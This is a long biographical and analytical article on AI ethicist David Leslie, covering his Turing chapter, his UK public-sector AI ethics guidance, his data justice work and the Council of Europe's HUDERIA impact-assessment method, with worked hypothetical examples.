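# David Leslie's career: from political theory teaching to AI ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute

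## Training in political thought and university teaching, to 2018

David Leslie is a political theorist who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He is Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and Professor of Ethics, Technology and Society at Queen Mary University of London. Responsible innovation means considering a technology's social and ethical effects while it is being designed and built. Another David Leslie, Professor of Statistical Learning at Lancaster University, works in a field close enough for the two to be confused. According to CREST's *David Leslie*, a profile from a UK security research centre, the Lancaster professor develops machine-learning algorithms for decision making and exploration. Paper counts under the name are unreliable because some publication databases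 merge the two men. The entry *David Leslie* on the csauthors database, for instance, lists at least 27 papers from 2013 to 2024 and mixes guides to AI ethics with papers on Gaussian processes (a statistical method) and one on the properties of sintered silver.

### Degrees

Leslie trained in the history of ideas and in political science. He took a bachelor's degree at the University of Pennsylvania, an MPhil (a master's degree) in Political Thought and Intellectual History at Cambridge, and a PhD at Yale, according to *David Leslie*, a speaker profile from CogX, a London technology festival. The profile doesn't give dates or the subject of his bachelor's degree.

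Leslie's doctorate was in political science and dates from 2010, according to Boston University's *The BU Andrew W. Mellon Sawyer Seminar*, which introduces the fellows of a research seminar that Leslie joined in 2017. The university does not give the dissertation's title but says it covered the social, political and philosophical aspects of "radical alterity". Alterity, in philosophy, means otherness. Radical alterity usually means an otherness that does not fit into familiar categories, such as that of another person whom one has to deal with without ever fully understanding them. Leslie later used the word "alterity" in a chapter on Alan Turing.

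### Harvard, Yale and Princeton

Leslie taught at Harvard, Yale and Princeton before he moved to London. Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie* puts Princeton last. He received a Harvard teaching prize in 2014, but the Yale post is undated, so it is uncertain whether he taught first at Harvard or at Yale.

At Harvard he worked for the Committee on Degrees in Social Studies, which runs an undergraduate honours programme. Its students read classic social theorists such as Marx, Weber and Durkheim, and use history, economics, politics and sociology to study a problem they choose. Stanley Hoffmann, a scholar of international relations, helped to found the programme in 1960, according to Harvard Magazine's *Stanley Hoffmann profile* (2007).

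Undergraduates in Yale's programme in Ethics, Politics and Economics study moral and political philosophy alongside economics and political science. Boston University says that Leslie also helped to launch a new innovation centre at Yale. He was a lecturer at Princeton's University Center for Human Values, which supports teaching and research on ethics across the university's departments. Boston University calls it the "Tanner Center", probably confusing it with the Tanner Lectures on human values, which the centre hosts.

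In all three jobs, Leslie taught ethics or social theory to students from several disciplines, many of whom would not become philosophers. This was decent preparation for his next work, writing ethics guidance for civil servants.

The evidence for Leslie's Harvard years is thinner than the number of profiles suggests. Queen Mary University of London credits him with more than a dozen teaching awards, including the 2014 "Stanley Hoffman Prize for Teaching Excellence". The prize exists, and Harvard University's *Terry K. Aladjem*, a page on a lecturer who won it in 2007, gives its fuller name, the Stanley Hoffmann Prize for Excellence in Teaching in Social Studies. But the only sources for Leslie's award and his Harvard post are his own profiles. CogX, Queen Mary and *David Leslie*, a speaker profile from the medical publisher BMJ, describe both in almost identical sentences, with the same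 misspelling of Hoffmann, so they almost certainly copied one biographical note. A differently worded Boston University biography supports the Yale and Princeton posts but omits Harvard. None of this is a reason to doubt that Leslie taught there, since short academic biographies often leave things out.

### The chapter on Turing

Leslie was already writing about AI at least four years before his first fellowship in technology ethics. In September 2013 he gave a paper called "The Lures of Imitation and the Limitations of Practice" in Oxford, at the second conference on "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence", which the philosopher Vincent Müller organised. According to PT-AI's *Programme* (2013), the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the meeting with a lecture on rationality. Leslie's paper became a chapter, *Machine Intelligence and the Ethical Grammar of Computability*,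 in the conference volume that Müller edited in 2016.

The chapter contrasts two of Turing's ideas. The earlier comes from "On Computable Numbers", his 1936 paper. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a mechanical method could determine whether any given statement of formal logic is provable. To answer them, Turing had to define a mechanical method exactly, which he did by considering a person doing a calculation on squared paper. The person looks at a symbol, is in one of a limited number of states of mind, and follows a fixed rule about what to write, where to look next and which state to enter. Turing removed every other detail about the person, and the result is now called a Turing machine.

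The later idea dates from 1950, when Turing proposed in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine that does well imitates human conversation, regardless of what happens inside it.

Leslie thinks the imitation game, which most readers consider Turing's major contribution to the philosophy of AI, was a step backwards. In the abstract, he argues that Turing reached his 1936 results through "pragmatic and normative insights", and that the later picture of intelligence as "effectual imitation of the human mind" conflicts with those insights.

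"Normative" here refers to a standard that somebody can meet or fail to meet. A clerk who adds seven and five and writes thirteen has made a mistake, which a second clerk can point out and the first ought to correct. A planet also behaves regularly, but it cannot make a mistake because it isn't following a rule. Leslie reads the calculating person of 1936 as a rule-follower like the clerk, a participant in what he calls the "social practice of computing".

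Leslie takes his account of such practices from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, whom he places in a line of thinkers that includes the German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel. Brandom holds that to assert something is to make a move in a shared practice of giving and asking for reasons. The speaker gains a kind of authority, since others may now rely on the claim, and takes on a responsibility to defend it if somebody objects. Habermas similarly holds that speakers make claims that listeners may reject, and that they owe those listeners reasons. Apel holds that anyone who argues has already accepted certain obligations to the other people in the argument, so one can work backwards from the practice to its ethical preconditions. This idea explains the phrase "ethical grammar" in the title.

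The argument is roughly that Turing's definition of computation describes what a person does when following a rule, and that following a rule means being answerable to others for getting it right. The imitation game tests only whether a machine's outward behaviour resembles a person's, and something could produce the right behaviour without being answerable to anybody for it. On this argument, the game leaves out the feature of human calculation from which Turing's definition began.

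In a long note, Leslie adds a third precondition for computing as a social practice to the two he has already named, "intersubjective compositionality" and "agentially-situated generalizability". The first two seem to mean that people must be able to build up a calculation together from shared steps, and that each of them must be able to carry a rule over from one case to the next. Leslie presents the third as underlying the other two, and finds it in Turing's proof that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no mechanical method can solve them.

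That proof uses a trick called diagonalisation. Imagine a list of every endless sequence of 0s and 1s that some Turing machine can compute, one sequence to a row, and write s(n, n) for the nth digit of the nth row. Flipping each of those digits gives a new sequence d, with d(n) = 1 − s(n, n). It differs from the first row in its first place, from the second row in its second place, and so on, so it appears nowhere on the list. Now suppose a machine could inspect any other machine's rules and determine whether it will go on producing digits for ever or get stuck. Another machine could use this one to draw up the list and compute d. But then d would be on the list, which is a contradiction, so no machine can do the inspecting. Turing used this result to answer the mathematicians' question by showing that the general method they hoped for does not exist.

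Leslie gives the result an unusual interpretation. He writes that the person who calculates always faces an "irreducible factor of alterity", something that the procedure generates but cannot take in. "Alterity" is also a term in his dissertation. He regards the limit as a good thing because it keeps mathematics open and gives mathematicians a reason to go on talking to each other. The idea is striking, but it is the most speculative part of the chapter, and Leslie says he can only allude to it. The diagonal argument is formal mathematics and would hold even if nobody ever discussed it. Readers who share Leslie's view of computing as a social practice may find the interpretation illuminating, but the theorem is no reason for anyone else to adopt that view.

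Defenders of the imitation game can reply that Turing offered it as a substitute for a question he found too vague, not as a definition of thought. He allowed that a machine might think, but so differently from a person that it would fail the game. On this reading, the game provides evidence about machines and need not compete with the 1936 analysis.

The historical claim is also open to dispute. *Turing Diagrams*, a thesis held by Emory University, follows the imitation game through eight versions and presents it as extending Turing's earlier work on the universal machine (a machine that can run the rules of any other) to several interacting machines. If that is right, Turing's thought developed without the break that Leslie describes.

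The strongest objection to Leslie starts from his own premises. In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator may challenge anything the machine asserts. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator presses a sonnet's writer on why one phrase would not do as well as another. To answer such challenges, a machine would have to remember its assertions, draw out their consequences, and give reasons when asked, which looks much like Brandom's practice of giving and asking for reasons. Leslie can answer that the machine only imitates accountability, because nobody can hold it to anything once the conversation ends. That seems right for a parlour game but is less clearly true of every possible machine. On Brandom's view, a speaker's commitments depend on how the other participants keep score, and they could in principle keep score on a machine too. The remaining disagreement is over whether responsibility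 requires more than a place in such a practice, such as a body or something to lose, and Brandom's theory alone does not settle it.

So the chapter's claim that Turing contradicted himself is weaker than its distinction between producing an acceptable answer and being answerable for it. The distinction does not depend on what Turing thought in 1950.

### Fellowships in technology ethics, 2017 to 2019

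In the 2017–2018 academic year, Leslie held a Mellon-Sawyer fellowship in Technology and the Humanities at Boston University and moved from the philosophy of computing to the question of how institutions should govern it. The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation, an American funder of the humanities, set up the Sawyer Seminars in 1994 as what Boston University calls "temporary research centers". Boston University's seminar ran from 2016 to 2018 and dealt with the ethics of everyday life in a world that depends on computers. Leslie was one of five fellows that year, alongside specialists in Hegel, the philosophy of law, economic liberties and bioethics.

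According to CogX, he worked there on accountability, transparency, public participation in the governance of machine learning, and explainability, or how well people can understand why a system produced a given result. These subjects are close to the chapter's topic of who must give reasons to whom, though now a hospital, court or company that uses an algorithm owes the reasons. He was also writing a book on "ethics, politics, and economics in an age of extinction risk", according to Boston University.

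For the seminar's March 2018 meeting, Boston University's *BU Mellon Sawyer Seminar Focuses on Accountability, Ethics & Algorithms* (2018) announced faculty roundtables on algorithms in criminal trials, on privacy, and on AI in everyday objects. Questions for the first included how far judges and juries should defer to an algorithm whose workings no human can follow, and whether fairness can be quantified. Three of the other fellows, but not Leslie, helped to organise the roundtables.

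During the same year he took part in "Technology Ethics, Political Philosophy and Human Values: Ethical Dilemmas in AI Governance", a research collaboration at Princeton between the University Center for Human Values and the Center for Information Technology Policy. The information about his part in it comes from his profiles, but there is independent evidence for the collaboration. According to Princeton University's *CITP Conference* (2018), the two centres launched a joint initiative on ethics and AI in autumn 2017 and held a conference on 10 March 2018. The initiative brought philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists together with people who owned or built AI systems. Its stated aim was to set limits for the technology that respected human values and that engineers could meet.

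Leslie then held a fellowship at the Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in 2018–2019. Here too the profiles are the only source. MIT's *Fellows @ The Center* lists seven past fellows but not Leslie, though such a short list may well be incomplete. CogX called the appointment recent when Leslie was already Ethics Fellow in the Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme, which helped governments use data and AI, so he seems to have held the MIT fellowship alongside his new job in London.

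## Joining the Alan Turing Institute and writing guidance for UK public bodies, from 2018

Leslie joined the Alan Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme when it was new. The institute had launched it on 9 May 2018 under Helen Margetts, a political scientist who had directed the Oxford Internet Institute since 2011. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII’s Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018), the programme aimed to help policy-makers improve public services with data, to work out the ethical basis for doing so, and to make government a leader in technology again. Cosmina Dorobantu later directed the programme jointly with Margetts.

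The Alan Turing Institute encouraged officials to use AI in some of its work and urged caution in other work. In 2019 its researchers explored digital ethics with Greater Manchester, and in January 2020 an ethics review recommended a cautious approach to machine learning in children's social care. In 2024 the institute announced an estimate that AI could help automate about 84% of repetitive transactions across 200 government services.

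The dates of Leslie's posts are approximate. He was the programme's Ethics Fellow by 13 June 2019, when the University of Southampton's *Using AI in the public sector* (2019) gave him that title and reported the publication of his first guide. The long guide must have taken months to write, so he probably joined in 2018 or early 2019.

He also chaired the Institute's Data Ethics Group, a panel of academics from ethics, law, social science and data science. *Luciano Floridi to Chair Alan Turing Institute Data Ethics Group* (Floridi, 2017) announced the philosopher as its first chair. Floridi still held the post in November 2018, when the UK Government appointed him to another ethics board. CogX lists Leslie as chair while he was still Ethics Fellow, so he took over after that November and before his promotion to Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research. He had been promoted by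 December 2023, when UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI* used his director's title.

### The 2019 guide

In June 2019 the UK Government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and Government Digital Service published *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*. Its ethics chapter summarises Leslie's much longer *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), which he wrote for the people who run AI projects in the public sector. The government advises readers to consult Leslie's full text when they apply the recommendations.

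Leslie begins with six kinds of harm. AI systems can discriminate, because they find patterns in data from unequal societies. They can leave citizens with nobody to hold responsible for a decision, produce results that no one can explain, and invade people's privacy. They can also be unreliable or unsafe, which hurts people and wastes public money. The sixth harm, isolation, is less common in such lists. Leslie worries that too much automation would reduce contact between people, and that personalised services would show them only views like their own.

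Leslie next sets out four values drawn from medical ethics and human rights. "Respect" covers people's dignity and their freedom to run their own lives. "Connect" means protecting human relationships and including affected people in the design. "Care" is about everyone's wellbeing, while "Protect" covers equal treatment and the public interest, including the interests of future generations. A team uses these values to decide whether a project should go ahead. Leslie leaves the team to weigh them when they conflict.

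Four principles, with the acronym FAST, then govern how the team builds and uses the system:

- Fairness requires at least that a system does not harm people through biased or discriminatory results. It applies to the data, the model's design, its effects and the way staff use it.
- Accountability requires an unbroken chain of people who can justify each step, and records that let others check their work.
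- Sustainability has a broader meaning than the environmental one. It covers a system's long-term effects on people and society, and also its technical safety, meaning that it is accurate, reliable, secure and robust under difficult conditions.
- Transparency means being able to explain a result in everyday language and to justify both the result and the process behind it.

Leslie treats fairness and sustainability as qualities a system should have, and accountability and transparency as principles that let other people find out whether it has them.

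He proposes a "process-based governance framework" to turn all this into recorded decisions. This plan states who carries out each check, at which stage, when they must revisit it and how they record it. The records go into a digital process log. The team can then show auditors a detailed version and the public a simpler one, and withhold whatever must stay confidential.

The guide applies the main idea of Leslie's chapter on Turing, that producing an acceptable answer is different from being answerable for it. He argues that people who make judgements must give reasons for them, whereas AI systems are "inert and program-based machinery" and cannot be responsible for anything. A public body that hands a judgement to a machine must therefore make sure that a person still answers for it. Leslie describes explanation as depending on the human capacity "to give and ask for reasons", a phrase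 close to Brandom's.

Leslie writes that the factors behind a model's result are not its causes but reasons that support it, which people can then criticise. This step in his argument is doubtful, because an input can raise a score simply by having correlated with something in old data, and that may not be a reason for the result. The claim works better as a requirement that officials rely on a factor only if they could defend it as a reason.

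### How the guide would apply to a council

A council might want a model to rank referrals to children's social care so that social workers see the most urgent cases first. Leslie discusses a similar system.

The work starts in what government calls the alpha phase, when a team defines the problem and tries out solutions. The council completes a Stakeholder Impact Assessment, a set of questions about who the project will affect, which of them are most vulnerable and what exactly the model will predict. The last question is hard because the council wants to predict danger to a child, but its databases don't record danger directly. It needs a measurable substitute, which in Leslie's example is the removal of a child from home within a certain period. But removals are official decisions, so a model that predicts them partly predicts how officials have behaved. If officials intervened more readily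 in poor families, the model will tend to rate poor families as higher risk. Because the stakes are high, the council should also invite public comment on the assessment. It may decide that the project is unacceptable and stop.

If the team continues, it opens a Dataset Factsheet to record where the data came from, how staff processed them and what is missing. Families who rely on public services will have longer records than families who pay for private help. The team also has to look for hidden proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.

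Leslie advises using a model that people can follow, such as a decision tree, where it performs well enough. He says the council should use an opaque model only after weighing the risks, and only with tools that explain its results adequately. One such tool, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a family's score by comparing predictions with and without that input, across every combination of the others. With 15 inputs, this means running 32,768 (2¹⁵) combinations through the model. Leslie warns that SHAP assumes the inputs are independent of each other, which is unlikely for, say, welfare records and mental health records.

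The council must also decide what would count as a fair result. Leslie lists six formal definitions and notes that they conflict. To illustrate with a made-up example, groups A and B each have 1,000 families, with 200 in serious need in A and 100 in B. In each group, the model flags 80% of the families in need, and half of the families it flags are in need. By those two measures, it treats the groups equally.

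| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families in serious need | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged without serious need | 160 | 80 |
| Families not in serious need | 800 | 900 |
| Share of these wrongly flagged | 20% | 8.9% |

Yet a family without serious need is more than twice as likely to face an unnecessary investigation if it belongs to group A. Better programming cannot remove the conflict. If p is the share of families in need, t the share of those families that the model flags, and v the share of flagged families that are in need, the rate of wrongful flags is tp(1 − v) / [v(1 − p)]. When t and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the rate must differ too, unless the model flags no families wrongly or flags none that are in need. Leslie leaves the choice of definition to the council, but asks it to publish that choice, in plain language, in a Fairness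 Position Statement.

Before launch, the council checks the finished model against its original impact assessment, publishes the assessment, and sets dates for a public consultation and a review. It trains social workers neither to trust the score too much nor to ignore it out of distrust. Each result should come with a disclaimer that it rests on statistics about a population, not on knowledge of the particular family. If the model gives scores from 1 to 10, staff should also see the underlying probabilities, because two families who both score 9 may face quite different risks.

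The social worker must then interpret the score. If it is high because of a parent's mental health record and an old conviction, the worker must find out what those facts mean for this family now, and be able to explain the decision to the parents. Leslie calls this "translating out". The designers built human choices into the model when they selected its target and inputs, and somebody must turn its output back into terms people can discuss.

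After launch, in the beta phase, the council consults the public again and compares the system's actual effects with those the council predicted. It also checks whether circumstances have changed since the team trained the model. For instance, new benefit rules could change what a welfare record indicates about a family.

Following all of this would take a lot of time. Leslie calls the interpretive burden on the social worker "immense", although one purpose of such a model is to relieve an overburdened service. If social workers investigate each score as carefully as he recommends, the council may save little time, but without that care it loses the human judgement that is supposed to make the system acceptable. He allows lighter checks for systems where less is at stake than in ranking children's cases, such as one that sorts post.

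### Explaining decisions, facial recognition and COVID-19

Leslie was also a principal co-author of "Explaining decisions made with AI" (2020), which the Institute wrote with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The Oxford Internet Institute described this collaboration as already under way when the Public Policy Programme began, so Leslie did not start it.

The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision, and a responsibility explanation tells people who was involved and whom to ask for a human review. A data explanation covers what information the organisation used and how. The other three concern the steps taken to make the system fair, how safely and accurately it performs, and its effects on individuals and society. Someone who has been refused a loan might want the rationale, while a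 patient might care more about safety and accuracy.

The regulator and the Institute based this partly on two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, where members of the public heard from experts and discussed examples from medicine, recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors thought explanations mattered more in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine, where they tended to put accuracy first. They also generally expected an AI decision to be explained if they would expect an explanation for the same decision made by a human. Leslie had drawn a similar contrast in the 2019 guide, arguing that a doctor using a cancer detector mainly needs evidence that it is safe and reliable, while a social worker also has to make sense of a family's circumstances.

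Later in 2020 he published "Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies", an explainer that accompanied a BBC investigation. The BBC piece won a Royal Statistical Society award in 2021, according to his speaker profile for the SXSW London festival. Leslie mainly argues that discrimination entered these systems through a long history of design choices, including cameras and datasets that worked best for white faces. He argues that the resulting errors can deny people services and demean them. He does not think greater accuracy would be enough, because a system that recognised everyone equally well could still support mass surveillance.

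In "Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation" (2020), he argued that researchers should keep ethical safeguards despite the emergency, share data openly but responsibly, earn public trust and protect vulnerable people. In a 2021 BMJ article, he, Anjali Mazumder, Aidan Peppin and others argued that hospitals using AI against COVID-19 could give worse care to the people the disease was already hitting hardest. Some groups had poorer access to care, so they appeared less often, or less accurately, in the medical data used to train the AI.

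### From one guide to eight workbooks

According to the 2019 guide, a workbook with case studies and exercises would follow "shortly", but it took more than four years. The government made updating the guide a "key action" in its 2021 National AI Strategy, and the Institute developed the update with public funding between 2021 and 2023. Leslie helped to run the launch event in November 2023, which had speakers from the House of Lords, the equality regulator and the Local Government Association, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Launch of the AI Ethics and Governance in Practice Programme*. UKAuthority reported that the Institute had published four of the eight workbooks by December.

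The series opens with *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2023), an introduction by Leslie, Rincón and nine colleagues. The other workbooks each apply part of the framework to one public service. The two on sustainability use urban planning, and the rest cover data stewardship in policing, fairness in healthcare, safety in transport, explainability in social care, and accountability in education. Each workbook has a version for workshop participants and one with teaching notes for the facilitator. The case studies are realistic but do not describe actual government projects. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator, helped test the exercises in the introduction.

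The four FAST principles also became six: sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. Safety no longer comes under sustainability, and data now have their own principle. Transparency is no longer listed, but its content remains. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a related guide for one department, puts openness about the process under accountability and keeps explainability as a separate principle. These changes make the framework easier to use, though the basic method of assessing, recording and reviewing is the same as in 2019.

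### Standing and use in government

The UK government still recommends the 2019 guide but does not require anyone to follow it. The safety section of its *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, last updated in December 2025, refers readers to the guide and the workbook on safety, and the framework's list of further resources includes the guidance on explaining decisions. The framework also tells teams to keep a process log and suggests a dataset factsheet, two of the main documents in Leslie's method. This looks like his influence, although other writers on AI governance recommend similar records.

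Part of the 2019 guide is dated. Leslie concentrated on models that classify cases or predict outcomes, and he explained tools that suit those models. The UK Government now warns that SHAP and similar methods may not work for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Leslie said in 2023 that the guide was widely used, according to UKAuthority, which gave no figures. *Useful Links*, a page in the AI standards of the environment department, Defra, lists the guide, but this shows only that staff there knew about it. The Alan Turing Institute says the workbooks were piloted with public sector organisations.

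The best evidence of the framework's uptake is the version the Alan Turing Institute prepared for the Department for Business and Trade in October 2023. The department wanted clearer rules for AI after advice from the Government Internal Audit Agency and the arrival of large language models. Jason Kitcat, its director of digital, data and technology, praised the approach in a foreword as "thoughtful, rigorous and rooted in public service values". The document includes templates for logs, bias checks and buying decisions. It shows that at least one department thought the method worth adapting, but not how many of its teams filled in the templates or whether any project changed as a result.

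One objection is that voluntary guidance changes little, because a team with a deadline can skip the impact assessment, or complete it after making all the important decisions, without penalty. The careful teams that will follow the guide are also those that need it least. However, a separate government scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, requires central departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making, according to the AI Playbook from the UK Government (2025).

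The guidance can help public bodies meet duties they already have. Leslie points out that fairness, accountability and transparency are legal requirements whenever a system processes personal data, and equality law also applies to public bodies. These laws leave many day-to-day decisions to the team. A team that has followed the guide will have evidence of its reasoning if a court, regulator or auditor asks for it. The Department for Business and Trade adopted the framework partly because of advice from auditors.

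This is a good defence of the guide's record-keeping, but it is less convincing for the more demanding recommendations, such as consulting the public before a model exists and again after its launch. Auditors are less likely to insist on those, and a council can often legally leave them out.

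## The Queen Mary professorship, the research team and the Council of Europe, from 2021

### The chair at Queen Mary

Queen Mary University of London made Leslie Professor of Ethics, Technology and Society at its Digital Environment Research Institute, a centre for data science and AI, while he kept his post at the Turing Institute. The university's announcement, *The Digital Environment Research Institute Welcomes Professor David Leslie*, is undated. In September 2021, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) listed the Turing Institute as his only affiliation, so he may have joined Queen Mary after that. He had probably joined by November 2023, when the university publicised the launch of the workbooks.

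Queen Mary University of London described the chair as "research intensive", which presumably meant little teaching, a change for someone who had become known in American universities as a teacher. He was the first of four strategic appointments to the new institute, where his field was trustworthy AI. The institute already handled Queen Mary's dealings with the Turing, and the university hoped that a professor with posts at both would strengthen its researchers' ties to the Public Policy Programme.

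### The research team

Leslie wrote the 2019 guide alone, but nearly all his large projects since then have been collaborations. Seven colleagues have repeatedly been his co-authors.

Christopher Burr, a philosopher, worked on assurance cases, the structured arguments engineers use to show that a system is safe. He and Leslie extended the idea to ethical goals in the article "Ethical assurance". Mhairi Aitken, a sociologist, had studied what the public thinks about uses of health data. Michael Katell had worked in Seattle with community groups that wanted to question the city's use of algorithms, and Morgan Briggs came from data science. Cami Rincón had researched what trans and non-binary people need from voice assistants. Antonella Perini and Smera Jayadeva are listed from 2022, first for work on data justice and then for the workbooks. Perini later wrote an article on generative AI with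 Leslie.

Burr, Aitken, Katell and Briggs worked with Leslie and Josh Cowls on a primer for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) explained how AI systems work, which rights they may affect and what legal options governments had. The same group, with Rincón in place of Cowls, then wrote the September 2021 proposal. Leslie is listed first on both, which usually means he led the work, but nobody has published an account of who wrote which part.

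### Data justice

Katell, Aitken, Briggs, Rincón, Perini and Jayadeva were also among Leslie's co-authors on a project about data justice, the study of who gains, who loses and who decides when organisations collect and use data about people. The Turing Institute carried it out for the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative that a group of governments launched in 2020. The project's twelve partner organisations in Africa, Asia, Oceania and Latin America included the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan and the Women of Uganda Network. The partners discussed drafts with local officials, developers and communities, because most academic work on data justice had come from Europe and North America.

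The main results, in 2022, were a long literature review, a collection of case studies and three practical guides, one each for policymakers, developers and affected communities. The team organised them around six "pillars": power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge.

Suppose a city wants to map an informal settlement from satellite images. Power concerns who ordered the map and whether the police could use it for evictions. Equity covers whether the city should collect the data at all, as well as whether the data are accurate. Access is about whether residents can get the map and have the means to benefit from it. Identity concerns the labels officials give people, such as "illegal occupant". Participation means that residents can change or refuse the project, not just comment on it. Knowledge means that the city treats what residents know about their own streets as evidence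 alongside the experts' analysis.

This goes further than the 2019 guide, in which a public body decides whether it has a good project and consults people about it. The data justice guides start with the body's power to make that decision. They are less helpful when the pillars conflict or when residents disagree among themselves. Some residents may want the map because it could bring them water pipes, while others may fear eviction. "Participation" does not determine whose view should win.

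### From a proposal to an adopted method

The Council of Europe set up its first AI committee, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), in 2019 to examine whether Europe needed a treaty on AI. According to his SXSW London profile, Leslie was an elected member in 2021–2022 of its bureau, the small group that steers the committee's work. The Council of Europe dates the committee to 2019–2021, so most of his term must have fallen in 2021.

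The committee finished a feasibility study in December 2020. One of its subgroups then asked the Turing Institute to work out how an organisation could assess an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Human rights specialists knew how to identify and involve the people a project might harm, and AI specialists knew how to check data and models, but the two kinds of expertise had developed separately. Leslie and colleagues wrote that they had found no clear precedent for combining them. They submitted more than 300 pages in September 2021.

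A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. Leslie became its specialist adviser and led the writing of the assessment method's "zero draft", the first version for negotiators to work on. By then the method was called HUDERIA, from "human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment". The SXSW London profile also lists him as a member of the UNESCO expert group that steers the implementation of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

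The Council of Europe adopted the treaty, the Framework Convention, on 17 May 2024. It requires governments that join to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets them choose how. HUDERIA is one method they can use. The committee adopted it on 28 November 2024, and the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) credits the Turing Institute with the original proposal.

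### HUDERIA applied to a hiring system

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 50,000 job applications a year and wants software to rank them, so that recruiters read only the top fifth.

The company would start with the context-based risk analysis, or COBRA, by writing down what the software is for, what data it uses, how much say the recruiters keep and whom it may affect. It would then look for risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. Some come from the setting, such as a history of discrimination in recruitment. Others come from the design. If the developers trained the software on past hires, for example, it may have learned the preferences of past managers. A third group comes from how the company will use the software, for instance if recruiters have no training or rejected applicants have no way to complain.

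Next, the company lists the rights at stake, which here include equal treatment and privacy. For each possible harm, it makes a first estimate of scale (how serious the harm would be), scope (how many people it would affect and for how long), reversibility (how far the company could restore those people to their earlier position) and probability.

The Council of Europe also suggests "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all. Could the company solve its problem better by writing clearer job advertisements or hiring two more recruiters? Does it have the data and staff to run the software safely? The company may abandon the project at this point. If the analysis had shown little or no risk, as it might for software that only schedules interviews, the company could skip the remaining parts.

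The second part is stakeholder engagement. The company works out which applicants are most at risk and have least influence over the design, perhaps disabled people and parents returning to work. Team members also consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice, an exercise called "positionality reflection". A team of graduates who have never been out of work may not realise what a two-year gap on a CV can mean. The company then decides what it wants to learn, chooses a method such as interviews or a workshop, and carries it out.

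In the third part, the risk and impact assessment, the company examines how each harm could happen. Suppose a parents' group has pointed out the problem with gaps in employment, and tests confirm that the software marks applicants down for them. The harm is more serious for someone who has already been unemployed for a long time. It could also be wider than the company can tell from its own figures, because if other supermarkets use the same product, one applicant may fail everywhere for the same reason. The Council of Europe recommends looking for such combined effects. The harm is also hard to reverse, since somebody else now has the job.

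Finally, the company writes a mitigation plan, with four options in order of preference. It can avoid the harm by removing career gaps from the data, or reduce it by having a recruiter read every low-ranked application that has a gap. ICT4Peace's *HUDERIA*, a notice from a Swiss foundation, similarly lists adjusting the algorithm or adding human oversight as remedies for a biased hiring system. If the harm has already happened, the company can restore applicants' position by reconsidering them for the next vacancy, or compensate them if nothing else works. The plan sets out who is responsible for each step and how applicants can complain. The company repeats the assessment when things change, such as when the supplier updates the software.

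### What changed between 2021 and 2024

The adopted text kept much of the team's design, including the order of the first three parts and four of the five steps of stakeholder engagement. It is far shorter, at 23 pages, and much less prescriptive.

In 2021 Leslie and colleagues proposed a long questionnaire whose answers would trigger warnings of three strengths. The strongest, a "prohibitive" risk factor, told the team to stop, for instance if it had found no legal basis for its system. They also gave each possible harm a risk index number:

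risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

The risk score is the sum of gravity and likelihood, each rated from 1 to 4, and a figure for the number of people, from 0.5 (up to 10,000) to 2 (over a million). A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. In the team's sample report, discrimination has a gravity of 3. The supermarket's 50,000 applicants add 1, so discrimination that is "possible" (2) would score 6, a moderate risk. If tests showed it was "likely" (3), the score would be 7, a high risk.

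Risk analysts usually multiply severity by probability. The team added them because it treated each step on the scales as a multiplication, roughly as on the Richter scale for earthquakes. Such scores work like logarithms, so adding them has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities. But this assumes that the steps are about equally large, and nobody has measured how many times worse a "critical" loss of dignity is than a "serious" one. The team called its results provisional and wanted stakeholders to review them. It also seems to have misapplied its own risk bands. It describes a serious harm likely to affect up to 10,000 people as high risk, although the score, 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, falls in the moderate band.

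The Council of Europe dropped the arithmetic, which had looked compulsory, and lets organisations combine the four variables using numbers, a matrix or judgement alone. The change is defensible given how rough the scores were, but two organisations can now follow the method, assess the same hiring system and reach different results.

The adopted method also gives probability a larger role. The 2021 team used probability for the first screening, but followed United Nations guidance in ranking harms for action by severity, with probability excluded or secondary. Under the adopted method, organisations may weigh both severity and probability when they decide which harms to deal with first, so a grave but unlikely harm could move down the list.

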